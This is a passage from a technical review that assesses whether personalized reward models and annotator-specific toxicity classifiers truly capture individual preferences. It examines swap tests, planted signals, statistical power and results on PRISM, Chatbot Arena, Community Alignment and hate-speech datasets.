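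Replacing a user's history with another person's can lower accuracy even if the model hasn't learned the user's tastes, because the two histories also cover different topics. Romanova and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and replaced each user's history with increasingly similar ones.

| History given to the model | Accuracy | Loss compared with the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | |
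| Assembled from other users' items, with matching categories and similar text | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

When a user's history is swapped for a random user's, nine-tenths of the resulting loss disappears if the substitute history covers the same subjects. In a separate test on users the model had not seen in training, using their own history instead of a similar user's gave an advantage of 0.65 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2. A random swap can therefore reflect differences in topic rather than personal preference. For reward models, this problem is most likely in PRISM, where raters chose their own topics. Swapping parameters between raters who asked about similar things reduces it.

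A model's structure can also make a swap look damaging even when personalization doesn't help. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied video recommenders that learn how much weight to give each kind of information, such as a video's music or tags, for each user. On one dataset, giving users one another's weights lowered accuracy by 4.64 points, but even with users' own weights, the recommender was 0.69 points worse than one that used the same weights for everybody.

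The recommender used the same list of numbers to calculate the weights and to represent the user's general taste. When the researchers calculated the weights from a separate list, the effect of the swap almost vanished. The two uses of the shared list had probably adapted to each other.

Swapping only some of two raters' parameters can make predictions worse even when the raters have identical tastes. Suppose a model multiplies two personal numbers to get each rater's weight on length, and these are 2 and 0.5 for one rater and 0.5 and 2 for another. Both raters have a weight of 1, but swapping only the first number changes the weights to 0.25 and 4, which could spoil the predictions for both. Researchers should therefore swap all of a rater's parameters together. Even then, they should not treat worse predictions as evidence that the personal part is useful unless the model also beats the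 pooled one.

### Planting a signal

If none of these checks finds a personal gain, either the raters have no individual preferences that the model could use or the method cannot detect them. Researchers can test the method by adding a known preference to real data.

Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial disagreement between raters in the PRISM data. They chose one direction in the reward model's internal numbers, removed any existing preference along it, and altered the numbers so that one group of raters appeared to favor that direction and another group to oppose it. With 15 comparisons per rater, a direction fitted to each rater was right 88% of the time, while one fitted to everyone was right 57% of the time. Without the planted disagreement, the direction fitted to each rater was right 54% of the time and the one fitted to everyone 57%.

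This shows that the method can detect a gain of about 30 points from personalization, but a realistic gain might be 1 or 2 points. The planted preference is also a linear function of the model's internal numbers, which is the form the model assumes, so the test provides little evidence about tastes that take another form. A more useful test would plant progressively weaker preferences until the gain is as small as the one researchers hope to find, and would include some preferences that aren't linear.

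Zheng and colleagues planted preferences at four strengths and scored how well the learned weights identified each user's preference, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, the score rose from 0.57 for the weakest signal to 0.89 for the strongest. They conclude that a natural signal too weak to detect could not explain why per-user weights failed to help. But 0.57 is barely better than guessing, and they ran this check only once, so it is more convincing for strong preferences than for weak ones.

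### Results for each rater

An average gain of half a point could mean that everyone gained half a point, or that nine-tenths of raters lost 1 point and the remaining tenth, with unusual tastes, gained 14. The result also depends on whether the average is taken over pairs or over people. Raters in the PRISM test set of Eldagla and colleagues have between 8 and 32 held-out pairs, so averaging over pairs gives some people four times as much weight as others. Cai and colleagues calculate each person's accuracy and then average over people.

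They also report that, on PRISM, their own personalized model was right 64.8% of the time for the average known rater, but averaged only 37.9% for the tenth of raters it predicted worst. That is worse than a coin toss, so the model seems to have learned these raters' preferences incorrectly.

However, when each rater has few test comparisons, the model will predict some raters badly by chance. If its true accuracy were 65% for every rater, the worst tenth would average about 43% with 15 comparisons each, and about 37% with 10. So the 37.9% figure may not reflect any real difference between raters. To check, researchers can identify the worst-predicted raters using half of the test comparisons and measure accuracy for those raters on the other half. If the low scores were due to chance, accuracy on the second half will return to the average.

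Romanova and colleagues had the same problem with about five test items per user. The tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for about half of the total effect of swapping histories, but the concentration was nearly as high among simulated users who all had the same underlying effect. It is therefore little evidence that personalization matters a great deal to a few people. The effects varied slightly more among real users than among simulated ones, so there may be some real differences, but the data could not show which users benefited. Romanova and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of test items per user.

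Individual gains are hard to measure for the same reason. If the personalized and pooled models disagree on 20% of comparisons, one rater's gain over 15 comparisons has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Results for groups are more reliable. Researchers could, for example, group raters by how often the pooled model mispredicted their training choices, then compare the gain from personalization across groups on the test data. Using the test data to form the groups would again select people partly by luck.

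### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose a pooled model is right 64% of the time and a personalized model 66%, and they disagree on 20% of comparisons. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the personalized model alone is right on 11% of comparisons and the pooled model alone on 9%.

Score each comparison +1 if only the personalized model is right, −1 if only the pooled model is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the personal gain, δ = 0.02, and its variance is

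V = 0.11 + 0.09 − 0.02² = 0.1996.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent test questions needed to compare two models on the same questions. If each model gives a fixed answer, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ² = 7.85 × 0.1996 / 0.0004 ≈ 3,900.

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, meaning it would detect a real 2-point gain four times out of five. Detecting a 1-point gain at the same rate of disagreement would take about 15,700 comparisons.

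Testing both models on the same comparisons greatly reduces the number needed. With a separate set for each model, each set would need about 8,900 comparisons. Researchers should therefore report a confidence interval for the difference, not just one for each model. The separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, because they don't reflect that both models usually succeed or fail on the same comparisons.

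The figure of 3,900 assumes that every comparison is independent, but comparisons by the same rater are not. If personalization helps some people and harms others, a second comparison from someone it helps will probably favor the personalized model too. With m test comparisons per rater, the required number is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the scores of two comparisons by the same rater. If the true gain varies among raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is 0.10² / 0.20 = 0.05.

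| Test comparisons per rater | Total comparisons needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 15 | 6,700 | 440 |
| 200 | 43,000 | 215 |

Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error in a reading-comprehension test with several questions about the same passage, so the test would need nine times as many questions for the same precision. The multiplier above assumes that ρ is the same for every rater. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing estimates based on this kind of assumption with a standard error calculated directly from the clustered data.

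Existing benchmarks are often much too small to detect a 2-point gain. On the Chatbot Arena part of PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals that extend about 4 to 6 points on either side of each score. With the largest language model, their reward model with written personas scored 72.18%, compared with 71.48% for the pooled model. The percentages for these trained models fit a test set of 284 comparisons, so the lead probably amounts to two comparisons. With 284 comparisons, and the models disagreeing on 20% of them, the smallest gain the test could detect with 80% power is about 7 points. The PRISM part is larger, with intervals of 1.2 to 1.8 points on either side. The interval widths for the trained models suggest about 3,000 comparisons, enough to detect a gain of about 2.3 points if the comparisons were independent.

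Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues each ran their experiments 20 times with different random splits and reported the standard deviation. Every split reuses the same people and judgments, so these repeats do not replace a larger test, and a small standard deviation does not show that the result would hold for new raters.

Testing many methods also raises the chance of a false positive. If ten personalized methods are exactly as good as the pooled model, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will differ significantly from it at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for this across every pair of models tested and calculates how many test items a comparison needs.

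## Results on real raters' choices between chatbot responses

Five groups have compared personalized models with pooled ones on real people's choices between chatbot answers: Ryan and colleagues, who built PersonalRewardBench; Zhang and colleagues, who built P-GenRM; Lee and colleagues; Eldagla and colleagues; and Xu, Wei and colleagues, who wrote *PerSPL* (2026). *PerSPL* tests a shared-feature model that has the same design as LoRe but also learns from answers nobody has judged.

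| Researchers | Dataset | Pooled model's accuracy | Gain from personalization (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 68% to 71% | −2.5 to +1.4 |
| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | 62% to 64% | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues (P-GenRM) | Chatbot Arena | 67% and 71% | +5.5 and +2.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues (P-GenRM) | PRISM | 63% | +2.1 and +2.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | 60% | +1.7 |
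| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 79% | +2.8 |
| Eldagla and colleagues | PRISM | 63% | About 0 |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment | 67% | About 0 |

Accuracies in different rows are not comparable, because each research group chose its own raters and comparisons. The first four rows come from PersonalRewardBench, whose filter removed the easier comparisons. That filter is probably the main reason its pooled models score about 10 points lower on Chatbot Arena than the pooled model in the sixth row.

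Three of the five groups found a gain. In all three cases, the personalized model also had an advantage unrelated to the rater's identity, such as extra training data or a different training method.

### Written personas on PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues tested Llama models of three sizes. The table gives results for the two larger ones, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
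|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf language model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| The same, given a persona and past comparisons | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Group preference optimization | 56.7% | 58.1% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | Not run | 58.2% | Not run |
| PAL | 56.7% | Not run | 54.2% | Not run |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
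| Pooled model plus persona | 67.3% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Pooled model plus persona and past comparisons | 69.7% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

Across all three sizes, the three earlier personalized methods scored between 54% and 61%, well below the pooled models. But the pooled models probably had far more training data. The pooled models were trained on 23,025 Arena and 43,532 PRISM comparisons, while the whole filtered Arena set has only 1,338 comparisons, including those from test users.

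Tests on the same data and language model suggest that the data explains most of the gap. Lee and colleagues trained two of the same methods on the same PRISM comparisons as their pooled model, starting from the same language model. Variational preference learning scored 59.2% and PAL 60.8%, against 60.1% for the pooled model. The choice of language model matters too. Xu and colleagues ran both methods with the small, old language models in their released code. The methods scored 63.4% and 58.4% on Chatbot Arena, against 79.2% for a pooled model built on a modern reward model. Large deficits like these are therefore weak evidence about whether personalization works.

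Adding personas to the pooled model is a fairer test, because both versions start from the same model and train on the same comparisons. The personas made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.1 points on Arena and −0.5 points on PRISM over the three model sizes, with and without past comparisons in the prompt. The largest single change, a loss of 2.5 points on Arena, is about half the score's 95% margin of error.

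On Arena the personas also had little chance to help. Most users had too few comparisons for a useful persona, so only 4,169 of the 23,025 training comparisons (18%) included one, and a reward model that sees personas so rarely may never learn to use them. On PRISM, 59% of training comparisons included a persona and the test set is about ten times as large, so the absence of a gain there is more informative.

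### Off-the-shelf language models given a person's history

Personas and past comparisons helped language models that had no training on these datasets, raising the 70B Llama model's accuracy by 5.3 points on Arena and 2.6 on PRISM. Almost all of the gain came from the past comparisons. With the comparisons alone, the model scored 62.0% on Arena. With the persona alone, it scored 53.7%, 3 points worse than with no information about the user. The persona alone did help the 8B model.

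Some of this help may not come from learning the individual's preferences, because a few comparisons from one Arena user also show a language model what Arena users in general choose. A pooled model learns this in training. Showing the language model a different user's comparisons would separate the two effects.

Ryan and colleagues ran a version of this swap on the personas themselves. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona was a strong match for its own participant's statement and for a randomly chosen participant's. The personas written by the 70B model matched their own participant 56% of the time and a random one 46% to 47% of the time. So they contain some individual information but mostly describe what people have in common.

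Larger and newer language models gained less consistently. Ryan and colleagues ran the first four models in this table, and Zhang and colleagues ran o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

| Model | Arena, no user information | Arena, with SynthesizeMe | PRISM, no user information | PRISM, with SynthesizeMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2% | 64.7% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.9% | 61.8% | 56.1% | 58.9% |
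| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 66.4% | 56.5% | 57.8% |
| o3 | 64.5% | 67.7% | 56.3% | 58.5% |

Both Gemini models did worse on Arena with the personas. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained them on the public Arena data, which would explain their high scores without any user information. On PRISM, every model gained between 0.5 and 2.8 points with the personas, but none reached 59%, while a pooled Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 64%. Training on the preferences of PRISM participants as a group therefore helped more than providing a written description of the individual. As noted earlier, PersonalRewardBench's filter probably exaggerates this difference. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may infer more from the same history.

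Zhang and colleagues improved o3's results with a prompt that asks for a persona and weighted criteria suited to each question. With this prompt, o3 reached 69.1% on Arena and 63.9% on PRISM, and the PRISM result was 7.5 points higher than o3's with no user information. The prompt also has places for the participant's stated wishes about the chatbot's style and for scores for how much they valued qualities such as factuality, so some of the gain on PRISM may come from what participants said about themselves rather than from their past choices.

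They measured the value of each kind of information separately on a 15% sample of PRISM.

| Information given to o3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The participant's self-description | 63.2% |
| Age, education, religion and other demographics | 63.3% |
| Scores for how much qualities such as factuality matter | 63.6% |
| A persona that o3 wrote first | 64.0% |
| The participant's wishes for the chatbot's answers | 64.2% |
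| Persona, wishes and scores together | 66.2% |

Only the information about the person changes in this comparison. The baseline is 6 points higher than o3's score on PersonalRewardBench, probably because the sample includes easier comparisons. Adding a sentence from the participant about what they want from a chatbot improved the score by 1.8 points, twice as much as adding their demographics, and all the information together improved it by 3.8. The researchers give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could be noise. Still, the combined gain is some of the better evidence that PRISM participants have individual preferences that a model can use.

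### What P-GenRM's lead consists of

P-GenRM, which writes a persona and criteria before scoring each answer, has the largest reported lead over a pooled model on PersonalRewardBench. With 8 billion parameters, its accuracy was 72.7% on Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, against 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled model of the same size. With 70 billion, it reached 73.4% and 66.2%, against 71.1% and 63.4%. The pooled models were trained on the unfiltered data, as in Ryan and colleagues' tests, so a shortage of training comparisons does not explain their lower accuracy.

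The pooled models were trained only on the raters' choices, whereas P-GenRM first learned to imitate evaluations by o3, a much stronger model than an 8B Llama. Zhang and colleagues removed P-GenRM's training stages one at a time to see how much each contributed.

| 8B model | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no training or user history | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| After imitating o3 | 66.8% | 57.1% |
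| After reinforcement learning | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| After extra training on difficult comparisons | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Pooled reward model, for comparison | 67.2% | 63.3% |

On PRISM, the model was only half a point ahead of the pooled one until the last stage, which trains on difficult comparisons. That stage could also help a model with no information about the rater. The researchers do not report training a model through the same three stages without the rater's history. That comparison is needed to measure how much the history contributes.

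One reported comparison is close to the parameter swap from the previous section. P-GenRM reached 73.6% on Arena and 65.8% on PRISM when it averaged eight scores based on the rater's own history, but only 66.9% and 57.7% when it averaged eight scores based on similar raters' histories. Using the rater's own history therefore raised the result by about 7 points on Arena and 8 on PRISM.

This shows that P-GenRM relies on the history, but not that it needs the history to beat a pooled model. With similar raters' histories, its accuracy on PRISM fell well below the pooled model's, so the wrong history misled it. A rater's history can also include earlier turns of the same conversation, which match the subject of the current question better than anyone else's history could. In the news-sorting test described earlier, differences in topic accounted for nine-tenths of the damage from a random swap.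 Zhang and colleagues chose raters with similar inferred preferences rather than random ones, but those raters may still ask about different things.

Most of the further improvement from averaging also doesn't depend on similar raters. Averaging 32 scores based on the rater's own history raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6% on Arena and from 65.3% to 67.7% on PRISM. Averaging 16 such scores with eight based on similar raters gave 75.9% and 68.1%, which is 0.3 and 0.4 points higher. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in what a language model writes, and it would do the same for a generative model that wasn't personalized.

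One result does suggest that P-GenRM helps people whose choices the pooled model predicts poorly. The researchers sorted PRISM users into 50 groups by their inferred preferences, with 18 to 930 comparisons per group. When they weighted every group equally, the 70B pooled model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.6%, while the 8B P-GenRM stayed at 65.2%, so its lead grew from about 2 points to 4.6. The groups come from descriptions that a language model wrote from the same users' choices, so they may suit P-GenRM better than a pooled model.

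### Smaller gains with real raters

Lee and colleagues tested their variational model on 1,246 PRISM participants, half of them known raters and half new. From each set of answers, they kept only the comparison between the participant's highest-scored and lowest-scored answers. This left about nine comparisons per person for learning their preferences and about nine for testing. All the trained models again started from Qwen3-0.6B.

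| Model | Known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf language model | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| Variational preference learning | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| Pooled model | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| LoRe | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 62.1% | 61.6% |

The test covers about 11,000 comparisons, enough to measure a gain of 1.7 points. If the two models disagreed on 20% of comparisons, the gain would be about four times its standard error. Comparisons from the same rater are not independent, which makes the gain somewhat less certain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

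A weak pooled baseline is more plausible. Lee and colleagues also report log loss, the training penalty averaged over the test comparisons, where lower is better. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.693. Their pooled model scored 0.686, and the personalized model scored 0.635. The pooled model was right 60% of the time, but it was so overconfident when wrong that its probabilities were barely more useful than always answering 50%. This is typical of a model that has overfitted its training data.

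The personalized model's advantage may come from a training adjustment that makes it less confident when a rater's features favor different answers. Replacing this adjustment with the standard training penalty lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%. A single model that gives all raters the same feature weights could use the same adjustment, but Lee and colleagues do not report such a version, or a test with raters' weights swapped.

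The same model beat the pooled one by 5 points on PersonalLLM's most varied simulated raters, almost three times its lead on PRISM. On human choices between Reddit summaries, made by 40 annotators, it led by 2 points when each known rater supplied 150 comparisons.

PRISM has little data on each rater, whereas Xu and colleagues selected the most active users of Chatbot Arena, 38 people with at least 25 training comparisons each. In each of five runs, they randomly made half of these users known raters, with 25 comparisons each, and half new raters, with 12 each. Their model, PerSPL, scores answers that nobody has judged and, for each rater, adds the ones it is confident about to the training examples.

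| Model | Known raters | New raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 80.3% | 76.9% | 78.6% |
| Pooled model | 80.3% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| LoRe | 81.3% | 78.4% | 79.8% |
| PerSPL | 83.0% | 81.0% | 82.0% |

PerSPL and LoRe both give each rater a few weights on the same frozen features. LoRe received the same labeled comparisons as the pooled model, so its 0.6-point lead over the pooled model is the better estimate of what personal weights add here. PerSPL's extra 2.2 points came with unjudged answers, which only it received. Existing methods can train pooled models on unjudged answers, but Xu and colleagues left them out of the comparison because they cannot represent differences between users. A pooled model with the same extra data might have gained as much.

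The sample is also small, with 571 test comparisons from 38 users, so PerSPL's lead over the pooled model amounts to about 16 comparisons. If the two models disagreed on 20% of comparisons, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, and a 2.8-point lead could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points for PerSPL's lead over LoRe, but this reflects only the variation between their five runs, which all used the same 38 people.

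PerSPL's gains on Reddit summaries seem more impressive, but the pooled model it was compared with was probably poorly fitted. With 100 comparisons per known rater, PerSPL correctly predicted 70.4% of real annotators' choices, against 63.8% for the pooled model. Training on the annotators' own comparisons should help, yet the pooled model scored slightly below the off-the-shelf model's 64.5%, and its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Without the unjudged answers, PerSPL still scored 69% to 70%, while LoRe, which has the same structure, scored 66.8%, so differences in tuning can evidently change these results by about 3 points.

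The other two benchmarks in *PerSPL*, PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2, use simulated raters. HelpSteer2 starts from human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, but a formula combines those ratings to produce each simulated rater's choices. PerSPL beats the pooled model by about 7 and 8 points on these benchmarks, but those leads don't measure how much real people differ.

### A null result on PRISM and Community Alignment

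Eldagla and colleagues' model has a shared part and a personal part. They learned up to 20 features from the internal numbers of a frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the model on 1,029 raters from PRISM, with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each, and on 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 comparisons.

The shared part of the model raised accuracy from 64% to 67% on Community Alignment and from 59.0% to 63.3% on PRISM. Another fit, on a single split of Community Alignment, reached 70.5%, so the size of the improvement depends on the details of the fit. One group's preferences also predicted another's well. The researchers divided 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. In predicting the second half's choices, the two directions differed in accuracy by no more than 0.2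 percentage points.

This shared taste carried over poorly to a different dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, worse than the off-the-shelf model. What a pooled model learns therefore depends heavily on how the researchers collected the data, including which models wrote the answers. The longer response won only 51% of the time on Community Alignment, so the model is not simply learning to prefer longer answers.

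The personal part did not improve accuracy. Setting it to zero on Community Alignment changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points (−0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across runs), and raters' own directions did no better than other raters' directions. Fitting the personal part to new raters' comparisons never beat using the shared part alone.

The test was probably large enough to detect a modest gain. Community Alignment supplied 9,010 held-out pairs, but each choice among four answers yields three pairs that are not independent. Counting each choice once leaves about 3,000 comparisons. If the versions with and without the personal part disagreed on 5% of comparisons, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 1.1 points. A gain as large as Lee and colleagues' would probably have shown up.

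LoRe did worse in the same experiment. It fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, 3 points below the off-the-shelf model. It had too much freedom to fit noise, since it nearly matched the off-the-shelf model when limited to a single feature. Eldagla and colleagues' own model fitted 72.5% of its training comparisons and predicted 67% of the held-out ones.

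### Why the personal part added nothing

These raters probably have some stable individual preferences, although the simplest explanation would be that they have none. On PRISM, o3 predicted choices better when given what participants had said they wanted, and P-GenRM did much better with a rater's own history than with similar raters' histories. These preferences could still be too weak to improve many predictions, which would also fit the tiny gain Chen, Zheng and Zhu found on PRISM.

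Too little data per rater is a reasonable explanation for the lack of gain from personalization on PRISM, but a poor one for Community Alignment. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain there even among the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250. Community Alignment's answers were also deliberately varied, so they weren't too similar to reveal people's tastes. Similarity is more likely to be a problem in PRISM's later turns, where raters compare two answers from the same model.

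The planted-signal test from the previous section shows that 15 comparisons per rater can be enough under favorable conditions. The method put raters in the right group 98% to 100% of the time. Results were similar for all three planted directions, one random and two based on confidence and fluency.

But the planted tastes were strong. The weaker of the two strengths tested was half the typical size of the difference between two real responses, and it gave an accuracy of about 88%. Making the signal eight times stronger raised this by only 1 to 2 points. Each rater also had one of only two possible tastes, so the method had to learn little more than which of the two each rater had. In separate runs with groups of simulated raters whose tastes varied more, the method matched only about half of all the raters to their own planted direction.

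Using only English conversations may have made the Community Alignment raters more alike. Two-thirds of that dataset is in other languages, and comparing raters across its five countries would be one of the better ways to find strong differences. The null result therefore applies to a narrower population than the full dataset covers.

The remaining explanation is that the frozen features lack the information that distinguishes raters. Skywork's developers trained the reward model to predict preferences in general, and refitting a model trained that way did not recover individual tastes in Barreto and colleagues' experiment with simulated raters. Eldagla and colleagues could not test this explanation with their planted signal or their simulated raters, because they planted the signal in the frozen features and defined the raters' tastes as directions in the same features.

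The studies that found gains on PRISM, by Lee and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, fit this explanation because both trained the language model itself instead of relying on frozen features. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that the gains came from better training and had little to do with individual taste. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these features and this data.

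Lee and colleagues' model is the most direct way to test the two explanations, because its features come from a language model trained together with the raters' weights. If giving every rater the average weights lowered its accuracy on PRISM to the pooled model's level, and a separate model trained with shared weights did no better, frozen features would probably explain the null result. If accuracy stayed near 62%, the gain would have come from the training method, and the evidence for individual preferences in PRISM would come mainly from the tests with o3.

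## Results on individual annotators' labels for offensive and unsafe text

By 2021, before they had chatbot comparisons to work with, researchers were training models to predict whether a particular person would label a text as hateful, toxic or unsafe. These models have shown clearer gains than the ones in the previous section. The data suits the task because several people usually label each text, and many of them label dozens or hundreds. However, a label also depends on how readily a person objects to text in general, which has little effect on a comparison between two answers.

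### Why researchers questioned majority voting

Developers of toxicity filters usually collect three to five labels for each text and keep only the majority's answer. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that this discards systematic differences between people. They cite an earlier study in which feminist and anti-racist activists consistently disagreed with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech.

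Voting can also produce contradictory labels even when every annotator is consistent. If most of one panel finds a phrase offensive and most of another panel does not, two posts with that phrase get opposite labels.

Davani and colleagues therefore kept every label and gave their model a separate output for each annotator. A shared language model, BERT, turns a post x into 768 numbers, h(x). Annotator j's output then gives the probability that j will label the post hateful:

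P(j labels x hateful) = σ( w_j · h(x) + b_j ).

This is the shared-feature design described earlier, plus an offset b_j, which makes the annotator more or less likely to label any post hateful.

The model was tested on the Gab Hate Corpus, which has 27,665 social media posts, each labeled by about three of 18 annotators. The performance measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

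| Model | F1 on the majority's label | F1 on each annotator's own label | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | Not tested | 21 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158 minutes |
| Shared model, one output per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22 minutes |

The shared model predicted the majority's label better than a model trained on that label. The experiment does not measure how much personalization improves predictions of individual labels, because Davani and colleagues never tested the majority model on those labels, and 63.2 and 57.3 are scores on different tasks.

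The method also needs many labels per person. The Gab annotators averaged 4,807 labels each. The shared model was also tested on Reddit posts labeled for emotion by 82 annotators, some of whom had labeled fewer than 100 posts. There it beat the majority model on only two of six emotions. When the data included only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, but mostly by margins within the variation between runs.

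### Predicting a chosen jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user of a toxicity filter specify a jury to judge comments, such as six conservatives and six liberals. For each comment, the system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and returns the median verdict.

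The dataset has 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. If any rating above 0 counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagree 36% of the time. The model combines a language model's representation of the comment with numbers learned for each annotator and for each of their groups, such as a gender or a political affiliation. The group numbers help predict ratings by people who supplied few, and the individual numbers capture how a person differs from their groups.

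On new comments, a standard model that made one prediction for everyone missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version that used only groups and 0.61 for the full model. The standard model's errors also differed more between Black annotators (1.12) and Asian annotators (0.83) than the full model's did (0.65 and 0.62).

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset would imply, and they changed 14% of the filter's decisions. The moderators were choosing whose views should prevail, so the 14% does not measure accuracy.

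It is unclear how much of the drop from 0.90 to 0.61 reflects taste. Gordon and colleagues cite a finding that a standard toxicity model predicts individuals' labels far more accurately if it adds a fixed positive or negative offset for each annotator, but they did not include such a model in their comparison.

### Separating strictness from taste about content

Suppose the probability that annotator i labels text x toxic is

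σ( r(x) + b_i + d_i(x) ).

As in the earlier breakdown of a score, r(x) is the general view of the text and d_i(x) is the annotator's own stable reaction to it. The term b_i is now the annotator's strictness instead of generosity. In this example, d_i is zero for both annotators, so they differ only in strictness.

| Text | r(x) | Lenient annotator (b = −1.5) | Strict annotator (b = 1.5) | Average |
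|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 8% | 62% | 35% |
| 2 | 0 | 18% | 82% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 38% | 92% | 65% |

A pooled model predicts "not toxic" for the first text and "toxic" for the third, and guesses on the second, so it is right 60% of the time. A model that has learned each annotator's strictness always predicts "not toxic" for the lenient annotator and "toxic" for the strict one, and it is right 79% of the time. It gains 19 points without using the texts, even though the two annotators rank them identically. If the annotators had to pick the more toxic of two texts, the strictness term b_i would cancel, and knowing who was choosing would not improve the predictions.

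The simplest way to separate the effects of strictness and content is to test a third model that adds one offset per annotator to the pooled score. Its gain over the pooled model comes from strictness, and any further gain by the full personalized model comes from content. On a five-point scale, each annotator needs four cutoffs instead of one offset, because some people avoid the ends of the scale.

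Researchers can also take pairs of texts that one annotator labeled differently and count how often the model gives the more harshly labeled text the higher score. An offset for the annotator's strictness cannot change the order of two texts, so it does not affect this count. A third option is to swap parameters only between annotators with the same label frequencies.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, ran an experiment that comes close to the first test. They gave BERT-style models two descriptions of each annotator. The first is a learned embedding, which can capture any pattern in the person's labels. The second is

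E_i = f_i1 L_1 + … + f_iM L_M,

where L_m is a learned list of numbers for label m, and f_im is the share of the annotator's training labels that were m. It depends only on how often the person uses each label, so it can convey strictness but not which texts the person objects to. The table shows accuracy on known annotators with BERT's base version.

| Information used | Offensive tweets (2 labels) | Emotions (4 labels) | Funnier of two texts (3 labels) | Sentiment (5 labels) |
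|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's most common label, no text | 63.6% | 36.7% | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| The annotator's own most common label, no text | 61.7% | 41.3% | 45.7% | 49.5% |
| Text only | 75.1% | 63.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Text and label frequencies | 76.7% | 68.5% | 56.7% | 62.9% |
| Text and learned embedding | 75.7% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 60.2% |
| Text and both | 75.8% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 64.6% |

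On sentiment, guessing each person's most common label without reading the text works better than a model that reads the text but ignores who is labeling it. The two descriptions together add 17.5 points, and label frequencies alone account for 15.8 of them. So the largest gain in the table comes mainly from how people use the scale.

Label frequencies produced a much smaller gain on offensive tweets, between 0.4 and 1.6 points across the six language models tested. The dataset's creators had removed workers who matched expert labels less than 70% of the time on tweets where the experts agreed. This may also have removed people with unusual standards.

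The humor data is the closest to chatbot comparisons, because annotators picked the funnier of two texts or called a tie. The learned embedding added 3.9 points, and label frequencies alone added 2.5. The frequencies can reflect only a habit of calling ties or of favoring the first or second position, so perhaps 1 or 2 points of the embedding's gain reflect sense of humor. The embedding's effect ranged from −2.4 to +4.1 points across the six models.

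An annotator's strictness may be relevant to which chatbot answers they prefer. Someone who flags many comments may just use the word "toxic" freely, or may dislike harsh language, in which case they would also choose the gentler of two answers. Labels alone cannot distinguish these people, but testing whether strictness predicts annotators' choices between a blunt answer and a gentle one would.

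### Demographics or past labels

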